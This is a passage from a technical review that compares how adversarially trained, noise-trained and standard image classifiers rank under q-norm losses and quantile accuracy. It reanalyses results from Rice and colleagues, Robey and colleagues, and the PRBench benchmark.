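|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, box | 26% | 45% | 51% | 52% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, box | 11% | 35% | 45% | 37% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, transformations | 58% | 64% | 65% | 65% | 64% |

On the CIFAR-10 box, corruption training modestly reduces the mean loss and the PGD loss, which are the two ends of the scale, but it reduces the loss at q = 100 by 45%. This difference is the strongest case in these data for using an intermediate score. Part of the 45% may be estimation error, since the sampler may underestimate the loss by different proportions on the two networks.

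The network is still not safe from an attacker. At the perturbations PGD finds, its loss of 14.240 corresponds to a probability of about one in 1.5 million for the correct class. On flips, rotations, rescalings and crops, the lead is nearly the same from q = 10 to the highest loss found, so the choice of q matters much less there. However, that experiment included no adversarially trained network, so it did not test whether PGD training would change rank relative to the others as q rises.

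### Errors and confidence

All these rankings use cross-entropy, which depends on how confident a network is as well as on whether it is right. A network that classifies every image correctly but gives the correct class a probability of only 0.57 has a loss of 0.56, which is higher than the mean loss of the standard CIFAR-10 network.

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* compared 71 pairs of networks and found that the adversarially trained network was generally less confident than the standard one, whether its predictions were right or wrong. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) reports that, on clean CIFAR-10 images, a PGD-trained network had an accuracy of 83.11% and a mean confidence of 56.58% when it was right. A standard network had an accuracy of 95.08% and a mean confidence that rounds to 100%.

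Those figures give a lower bound on the loss. By Jensen's inequality, the average of −log p is at least −log of the average p, so the images that the PGD-trained network gets right add at least 0.8311 × 0.57 = 0.47 to its mean loss. For the standard network, the same contribution is practically zero. By comparison, the whole gap at q = 1 between PGD and standard training in Rice and colleagues' experiment is 0.28.

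The effect varies widely between versions of adversarial training. Another adversarially trained network in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* was right less often, on 76.37% of images, but its mean confidence on those images was 95.22%. Its correct predictions can add at most 0.09 to the mean loss. Two networks with the same kind of defense could therefore score quite differently at q = 1 for reasons that have little to do with their error rates.

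Confidence probably doesn't fully explain the order at q = 1. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, PGD-trained networks also made more errors than standard-trained ones under uniform noise from a box of radius 16/255, about twice the radius that Rice and colleagues used. The error rates were 24.9% against 13.8% for ResNet-50, and 21.2% against 12.3% for WideResNet-50, so standard training would probably beat PGD training at q = 1 under the zero-one loss too.

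At high q, lower confidence helps PGD training, because the largest losses come from confident errors. Confidence may therefore exaggerate the change in its rank at both low and high q. But confidence cannot be the only cause, because the difference in accuracy under attack is far too large. In the earlier results on CIFAR-10, an undefended network kept 1.25% accuracy under a gradient-based attack, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% in a different experiment.

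Two networks can also swap rank under zero-one loss, though perhaps at a different q. Suppose an undefended network gets 14% of images wrong under every perturbation and errs on the other 86% with probability 10^−50. A defended network gets 25% wrong under every perturbation, errs with probability 10^−50 on another 30%, and makes no errors on the rest. With x = 10^(−50/q), their zero-one q-norms are 0.14 + 0.86x and 0.25 + 0.30x. These are equal at q ≈ 71, above which the defended network has the lower norm. If the rare errors have probability 10^−9 instead, the swap comes at q ≈ 13. The swaps that Rice and colleagues found therefore don't show that rankings by zero-one loss swap at the same values of q.

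Extreme confidence can also make high losses harder to find. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tested attacks on text classifiers and found that highly overconfident models appeared to gain two to three times as much robustness as models with ordinary adversarial training. The paper attributes this to disruption of the attack's search. For some of these models, only the scale of the logits had been changed. Both PGD and the sampler at high q follow gradients of the loss, so extreme confidence could cause them to miss high losses in the same way.

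### The gap that remains at q = 1,000

Even at q = 1,000, most scores are far below the PGD loss. On CIFAR-10, the standard network scores 4.991, which is 28% of its PGD loss of 18.142. The corresponding figure is 22% for corruption training and 56% for PGD training. On MNIST, the figures are 38% for standard training, 29% for corruption training and 69% for PGD training.

A gap this large can occur even with an accurate sampler. For the linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights, the true q-norm at q = 1,000 is 20% of the worst shift. If 4.991 is accurate for an image with the average PGD loss, the perturbations with at least half of that loss have a combined probability of at most (4.991/9.071)^1000, or about 10^−259. Probabilities that small are possible, since the corresponding one for the linear classifier is around 10^−545. The sampler may also have underestimated the q-norm, since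 on CIFAR-10 it made only 50 proposals between t = 0 and t = 1,000. The published scores are not enough to determine how much each cause contributes.

The six networks in the main comparison rank in the same order at q = 100, at q = 1,000 and under PGD, but how far apart they are depends on the measure. The standard CIFAR-10 network's score at q = 1,000 is 6.3 times the PGD-trained network's, while its loss under PGD is 12.9 times as high.

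Two of the MNIST networks trained for q = 10 show the risk of treating q = 1,000 as a substitute for the maximum. The network trained on random draws has a lower loss than the path-trained one at q = 10 and q = 100, a slightly higher loss at q = 1,000 (1.336 versus 1.307), and a much lower loss under PGD (3.722 versus 5.012). The 2% difference at q = 1,000 may be only sampling error.

### Later measurements

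The evidence for this ranking comes from Rice and colleagues, who in 2021 published measurements of about a dozen networks across two data sets of small images. No later ranking of defenses by q-norm appears to exist. The paper gives no error bars for the main comparison, so small differences, such as 0.039 against 0.043 on MNIST, may disappear if the networks are retrained. The large differences at high q are much less likely to depend on a single training run.

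*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, from 2026, reports new q-norm scores for only one ResNet-18 on each of three data sets, so they can't be used to rank defenses. It divides each score by what it calls the standard loss, which cancels in ratios of scores from the same data set. Between q = 1 and q = 1,000, the score rises by a factor of 5.1 on CIFAR-10, 2.7 on CIFAR-100 (a similar set of photographs in 100 classes) and 1.7 on Tiny ImageNet. For the standard CIFAR-10 network of Rice and colleagues, the factor was 11.0. The difference between the two CIFAR-10 factors may come from the network, the box or the sampler.

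## How defenses rank as the tail fraction shrinks

Quantile accuracy also runs from mild noise toward the worst case, but it counts only correct predictions, so a network's confidence cannot distort the ranking as it can with q-norms. Robey and colleagues introduced the score and used it to compare ten training methods on CIFAR-10, with noise drawn uniformly from a box of radius 8/255. The table shows the quantile accuracy of seven of them, as a percentage of all test images. DALE is an adversarial training method from their earlier work.

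| Training | Clean | Average under noise | ProbAcc, ρ = 10% | ρ = 5% | ρ = 1% | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 91.31 | 86.35 | 84.20 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Corruption | 94.21 | 91.15 | 86.35 | 84.15 | 79.19 | 1.08 |
| Tilted loss | 93.19 | 89.95 | 84.42 | 82.11 | 76.46 | 8.93 |
| q-norm | 85.07 | 84.41 | 79.50 | 77.96 | 74.76 | 3.24 |
| PGD | 84.38 | 84.15 | 83.18 | 82.90 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
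| DALE | 84.83 | 84.69 | 83.77 | 83.53 | 82.90 | 50.02 |
| CVaR | 93.82 | 93.77 | 91.45 | 90.63 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

All five forms of adversarial training that Robey and colleagues tested trail standard training at ρ = 5%, but four of them, including PGD training, lead it at ρ = 1%. The fifth, TRADES, penalizes predictions that change under attack and is still half a point behind at 1%.

CVaR training ranks first at all three tail fractions, but its accuracy under a PGD attack is only 0.71%. As the tail fraction ρ shrinks to zero, quantile accuracy approaches worst-case accuracy. PGD training must therefore overtake CVaR training at some ρ below 1%, unless a stronger attack would also reduce the PGD-trained network's accuracy to nearly zero.

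Robey and colleagues slightly overstate the lead of CVaR training. They report a lead of more than six percentage points over every baseline at ρ = 1%, but DALE is only 5.65 points behind. They also write that the lead grows as ρ decreases. From ρ = 10% to 1%, it grows from 5.1 to 9.4 points over standard training but shrinks from 8.3 to 6.2 points over PGD training, as one would expect if PGD training eventually overtakes CVaR training.

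On the other two data sets, PGD training beats standard training at every ρ on MNIST but trails it at every ρ on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. At ρ = 1% on SVHN, standard training scores 89.42% and PGD training 83.82%. The PGD figure may be wrong, since it is identical to the TRADES figure in the next row and would mean a drop of almost six points from ρ = 5%. CVaR training leads on both data sets, though by only 0.2 points over PGD training on MNIST at ρ = 1%.

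Robey and colleagues also compare the methods by CVaR, the mean cross-entropy over the worst 5% of perturbations, and CVaR training has the lowest loss on all three data sets. Lower confidence may again put the adversarially trained networks at a disadvantage. The q-norms that Rice and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this result. By the inequality between CVaR and the q-norm, their corruption-trained network has a CVaR of at most 0.05^(−1/10) × 0.546 = 0.737 at ρ = 5%. Their PGD-trained network has a CVaR of at least 0.733, its mean loss. Training on random noise is therefore at worst about level with PGD training at this tail fraction. At ρ = 1% the upper bound rises to 0.865, which is too high to rank the two networks.

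### The opposite result in PRBench

The 2025 benchmark *PRBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, is much larger, with 229 networks, seven data sets and ten architectures. It reaches the opposite conclusion. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 1%, quantile accuracy is 98.01% for PGD training, 94.90% for corruption training, 92.56% for CVaR training and 89.82% for standard training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally improves robustness to random noise "for free", and improves it more than methods designed for that purpose.

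Most of the disagreement comes from the denominator. Robey and colleagues divide by the number of test images, while Zhang and colleagues divide by the number the network classifies correctly without noise. The PGD-trained network in *PRBench* has a clean accuracy of 83.83%, so its 98.01% figure excludes about one image in six. The standard network's figure excludes about one in twenty.

Multiplying a *PRBench* score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both without noise and under enough of the perturbations. Everything under "all images" is calculated from the published figures, and the second-to-last column below shows how much the ranking changes. KL-PGD is a form of adversarial training whose attack is designed to move the network's output probabilities as far as possible from those on the clean image. AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's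 combination of four attacks.

| Training | Clean | ρ = 1%, correct images only | Average under noise, all images | ρ = 10%, all images | ρ = 5%, all images | ρ = 1%, all images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 94.17 | 94.90 | 93.3 | 92.1 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 0.0 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 98.14 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 85.9 | 44.8 |
| Standard | 94.85 | 89.82 | 92.6 | 90.1 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
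| AT-PR | 86.35 | 98.24 | 86.1 | 85.6 | 85.3 | 84.8 | 44.0 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 92.56 | 88.7 | 86.9 | 85.9 | 83.2 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 98.01 | 83.5 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 82.2 | 46.3 |

The conversion also works in the other direction. Dividing the scores of Robey and colleagues at ρ = 1% by clean accuracy gives about 97.6% for PGD training, 94.4% for CVaR training and 83.9% for standard training. Counted the *PRBench* way, their own experiment puts adversarial training first. (Both conversions are approximate, because noise occasionally corrects a wrong answer, and an image that the network gets wrong without noise may then pass.)

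### Which images to count

Zhang and colleagues think the code of Robey and colleagues probably includes misclassified images by mistake. They rightly argue that a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer under noise is not robust in any meaningful sense. But quantile accuracy requires the correct label, so an image that the network consistently gets wrong counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues also quote Li, Chen and Ho (2024), who hold that a misclassified input should have a robustness of 0. This supports counting such images as failures rather than leaving them out.

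A better argument for leaving out images the classifier gets wrong without noise is that it separates the effect of noise from ordinary errors. Testing whether a camera's noise is degrading a classifier requires comparing its answers with and without the noise, and those images only make that comparison less clear.

The drawback of counting only correctly classified images is that each network is scored on a different set. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image a cat is right on 10% of them, and perturbations never change its label, so it scores 100% at every ρ. ALP, an adversarial training method in *PRBench* with a clean accuracy of 73.98%, is a less extreme case. At ρ = 1%, it beats corruption training by 97.85% to 94.90% when only correctly classified images count, but loses by 72.4% to 89.4% when all images count.

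The images that an adversarially trained network gets wrong are probably the harder ones, and dropping them makes its score look better. We can't tell by how much from the published totals. The standard network fails on 14.8% of all images at ρ = 1%, including those it gets wrong without noise, and the PGD-trained network gets 16.2% wrong before any noise is added. The standard network might therefore pass on every image that the PGD-trained network classifies correctly, though this is unlikely. A fair test of robustness alone would compare two networks on the images that both get right without noise.

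Counting all images is better for deciding which network to deploy, because users need answers that are both correct and stable. It also matches the remedy of Bungert and colleagues, who require a classifier to get the original image right as well as enough of the perturbations. But the total alone doesn't show whether a network fails because of noise or because it was already inaccurate, so a tester should also publish clean accuracy.

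*PRBench* is inconsistent on this point. Its accuracies under attack count all images. Its figures for the generalization gap, which is the score on training images minus the score on test images, must also count all images, because the published gap under noise for PGD training is 11.4 points and a training score can't be that much higher than a test score of 99.63%. The gap for corruption training is 4.8 points. Zhang and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the gap, and the bound for adversarial training contains an extra term that grows with the radius of the box.

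### How the order changes

Whether the order of defenses changes between ρ = 10% and ρ = 1% depends on which images are counted. It hardly changes if only correctly classified images are counted. AT-PR, KL-PGD and PGD training lead throughout, within about a quarter of a point of each other, followed by corruption, CVaR and standard training.

If all images count, KL-PGD overtakes CVaR training between ρ = 10% and 5%, and standard training between 5% and 1%. AT-PR also overtakes CVaR training between 5% and 1%. PGD training stays last, but its gap to standard training narrows from 7.1 points to 3.0. Robey and colleagues' PGD-trained network, which had a clean accuracy of 84.38%, had already overtaken their standard network by ρ = 1%. Their standard network was also more fragile under noise than the one in *PRBench*. The ρ at which one kind of training overtakes another therefore varies between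 experiments, even on the same data set.

Shrinking ρ shifts the ranking in the same direction as raising q, which moves PGD training up. Corruption training still leads at ρ = 1%, but AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to zero, so the adversarially trained networks must overtake it at some smaller ρ. If each fivefold reduction in ρ lowered a network's accuracy by the same number of points as the drop from 5% to 1%, KL-PGD would catch up at about ρ = 0.02%, and PGD training at a few perturbations in a million. This extrapolation is crude, but a tester could check the 0.02% figure with about 50,000 random draws per image instead of the usual 100.

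Corruption training also leads at ρ = 1% outside CIFAR-10. The next table gives the same calculation, with all images counted, for the other *PRBench* data sets. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but more varied images, and ImageNet-50 has larger photographs in 50 classes. The MNIST network is small, with four layers, and is tested at radius 0.3. The other networks are all ResNet-18.

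| Data set | Standard | Corruption | CVaR | KL-PGD | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 50.5 | 64.6 | 60.7 | 62.3 | 55.9 |
| SVHN | 91.0 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 90.1 | 88.1 |
| CINIC-10 | 36.2 | 78.8 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 67.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 56.0 | 58.3 | 54.9 | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| ImageNet-50 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 73.3 | 69.0 | 62.9 |
| MNIST | 94.7 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Corruption training leads on four of the six data sets and nearly ties with standard training on ImageNet-50, where noise of this size does little harm to any network. On MNIST, every method except standard training scores about 98%. On the other five data sets, PGD training trails corruption training by 5 to 14 points, almost entirely because its clean accuracy is lower.

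### Two different results for CVaR training

The choice of denominator does not fully explain the difference between the two experiments. With all images counted, CVaR training scores 88.55% at ρ = 1% in the experiment of Robey and colleagues, and their corruption training scores 79.19%. In *PRBench*, CVaR training scores 83.2% and corruption training scores 89.4%. Corruption training beats CVaR training on six of the seven *PRBench* data sets, all but MNIST, with either denominator.

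The CVaR-trained network in *PRBench* also has a lower clean accuracy than that of Robey and colleagues (89.91% against 93.82%), but a much higher accuracy under PGD. It keeps 41.79% accuracy against ten PGD steps and 33.45% against 20, while theirs keeps 0.71%. But an attack that follows the difference between logits instead of cross-entropy lowers the *PRBench* network's accuracy to 0.0%, so its training has probably only made the cross-entropy gradient less useful, a failure of PGD that Croce and Hein had described.

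The tail fraction used in training is a likely cause of the difference. Robey and colleagues may have ended up with a value above 1, at which their algorithm reduces to corruption training. Their best network resembles the corruption-trained network in *PRBench*. Its clean accuracy is 93.82%, compared with 94.17% for the *PRBench* network, and its quantile accuracy at ρ = 1% is 88.55%, compared with 89.4%. Both networks have almost no accuracy under attack. The best "CVaR" result may therefore be a result for corruption training.

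If so, the odd result is that the corruption baseline of Robey and colleagues does no better under noise than standard training. Rice and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found that corruption training clearly helps under the noise used in training. The lack of any such gain suggests a problem with how Robey and colleagues set up the baseline, and it makes the advantage of CVaR training look larger than it probably is.

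### Larger radii and other noise

All the *PRBench* networks in the CIFAR-10 comparison trained on perturbations of radius 8/255, or about 0.03. Zhang and colleagues also tested them with stronger noise, up to a radius of 0.12, but for these radii they report average accuracy rather than quantile accuracy. The averages for ResNet-18 under uniform noise, counting all images, are as follows.

| Training | Radius 8/255 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
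|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6 | 72.3 | 58.5 | 44.6 |
| Corruption, uniform noise | 93.3 | 85.6 | 77.5 | 66.4 |
| Corruption, Gaussian noise | 92.8 | 89.8 | 86.0 | 79.6 |
| KL-PGD | 87.2 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 82.9 |
| PGD | 83.5 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 79.5 |

At a radius of 0.12, nearly four times the training radius, KL-PGD leads these five networks under both ways of counting, except that it trails PGD by a negligible 0.1 points when only correctly classified images count. PGD training has moved well ahead of corruption training with uniform noise. This reversal occurs in the plain average, with ρ unchanged, so a comparison of defenses can depend as much on the size of the box as on the score.

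The result does not hold everywhere. With all images counted at radius 0.12, corruption training with Gaussian noise scores 94.1% on SVHN, compared with 89.8% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-18. On ImageNet-50, corruption training with Laplace noise scores 72.3%, compared with 64.9% for the best adversarially trained network. ViT-L, a vision transformer and the largest network in the benchmark, scores 89.1% on CIFAR-10 after corruption training and 85.6% after PGD training.

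Every network in the CIFAR-10 comparison loses more correct answers under Gaussian and Laplace noise than under uniform noise of the same radius. At radius 0.12, the standard network keeps 47.07% of its correct answers under uniform noise, 30.6% under Gaussian noise and 29.79% under Laplace noise. The PGD-trained network keeps more than 91% under all three.

Most of this difference seems to come from the strength of the noise, not its type. Under Gaussian noise of radius 0.08, the standard, corruption-trained and PGD-trained networks keep 61.88%, 82.46% and 96.68% of their correct answers. Under uniform noise of radius 0.10, they keep almost as many, at 61.65%, 82.32% and 96.59%. The match makes sense if the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation equal to the radius and the software clips it to the box. The clipped noise would then have a standard deviation of 0.72 times the radius, compared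 with 0.58 times for uniform noise, making it as strong as uniform noise from a box 24% wider.

This also suggests that training on Gaussian noise helps so much at larger radii because the training noise was stronger. A modest increase in strength raised the network's average accuracy at radius 0.12 from 66.4% to 79.6% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. Networks trained on uniform noise of radius 0.12 might do better still. Without them, the results at that radius compare adversarial training with training on much weaker noise.

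Zhang and colleagues write that PGD training beats corruption training under all three kinds of noise in every setting. Their appendix has exceptions, even when only correctly classified images are counted. On SVHN with Gaussian noise of radius 0.12, ResNet-18 keeps 96.33% of its correct answers after training on Gaussian noise and 95.51% after PGD training. On MNIST with Laplace noise of radius 0.45, the figures are 99.48% after training on Laplace noise and 87.7% after PGD training. The MNIST networks were trained at radius 0.3, so PGD training does not always carry over to stronger noise.

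### Training time

Zhang and colleagues measured the time per epoch for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Standard and corruption training each took 3 seconds, KL-PGD 27, PGD training 30, CVaR training 61 and AT-PR 160. Over their 100 epochs, corruption training takes five minutes, PGD training 50 minutes and AT-PR almost four and a half hours.

CVaR training therefore takes about twice as long as PGD training, although Robey and colleagues had presented it as requiring considerably less computation. The ratio is similar for a larger network, WideResNet-28-10 (313 seconds for CVaR against 165 for PGD), and for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet (425 against 215). Adversarial training can also be made faster. Zhang and colleagues combined TRADES with a published method for filtering the training data, which cut the time per epoch from 25 seconds to 16 and left quantile accuracy at ρ = 1% practically unchanged.

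### Whether random noise needs its own training methods

From these results, Zhang and colleagues cautiously propose what they call a bold hypothesis, that there may be little practical need for separate methods that train for random perturbations because strong adversarial training already provides much of the benefit.

AT-PR is designed to lower the probability of error, yet on CIFAR-10 KL-PGD has higher clean accuracy, higher accuracy under AutoAttack and, when all images are counted, higher quantile accuracy at ρ = 1%. These results hold for all three convolutional networks on which *PRBench* tests both methods, and KL-PGD takes about a sixth of the time. A developer who needs protection from attackers has little reason to choose AT-PR, and no form of noise training would provide that protection.

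The hypothesis looks much weaker for a developer who expects only noise. Corruption training gives more correct and stable answers than adversarial training on most of the data sets, and on CIFAR-10 it takes a tenth of the time or less. Zhang and colleagues also combine seven measures, including training time, into an overall score, and adversarial training comes first when all seven have equal weight. But two of the seven are scores under noise that leave out misclassified images, and the researchers note that different applications call for different weights.

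The *PRBench* figures support a narrower version of the hypothesis. They give little reason to use an elaborate method such as CVaR training when plain corruption training is faster and usually scores higher. They don't show that adversarial training can replace corruption training.

Two members of the *PRBench* team have since worked on another such method. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir report consistent gains in average accuracy under random noise, and find that their weights can also improve PGD training on that measure. Because those weights play down the worst perturbations, the method could reduce accuracy under attack while improving it under noise. Its long gradient search also requires far more compute than corruption training. A comparison could support the method against the narrower hypothesis only if it included corruption training at the same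 noise strength and counted every test image.
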